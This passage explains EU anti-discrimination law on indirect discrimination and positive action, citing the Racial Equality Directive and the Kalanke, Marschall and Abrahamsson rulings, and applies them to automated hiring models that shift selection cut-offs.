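Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law gives more latitude than US law to correct indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart to disparate impact. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that particularly disadvantages people of one ethnic origin is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Like US law, EU law thus requires justification for the disadvantage, not equal selection rates. But the directive expressly lets member states take "positive action" to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, and the EU treaties allow similar measures for the under-represented sex at work.

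The EU's Court of Justice has set limits on positive action. In Kalanke (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer consider reasons specific to a male candidate. In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. A hiring model that changes cut-offs automatically, without considering the individual, resembles the rejected rules more than the accepted one.
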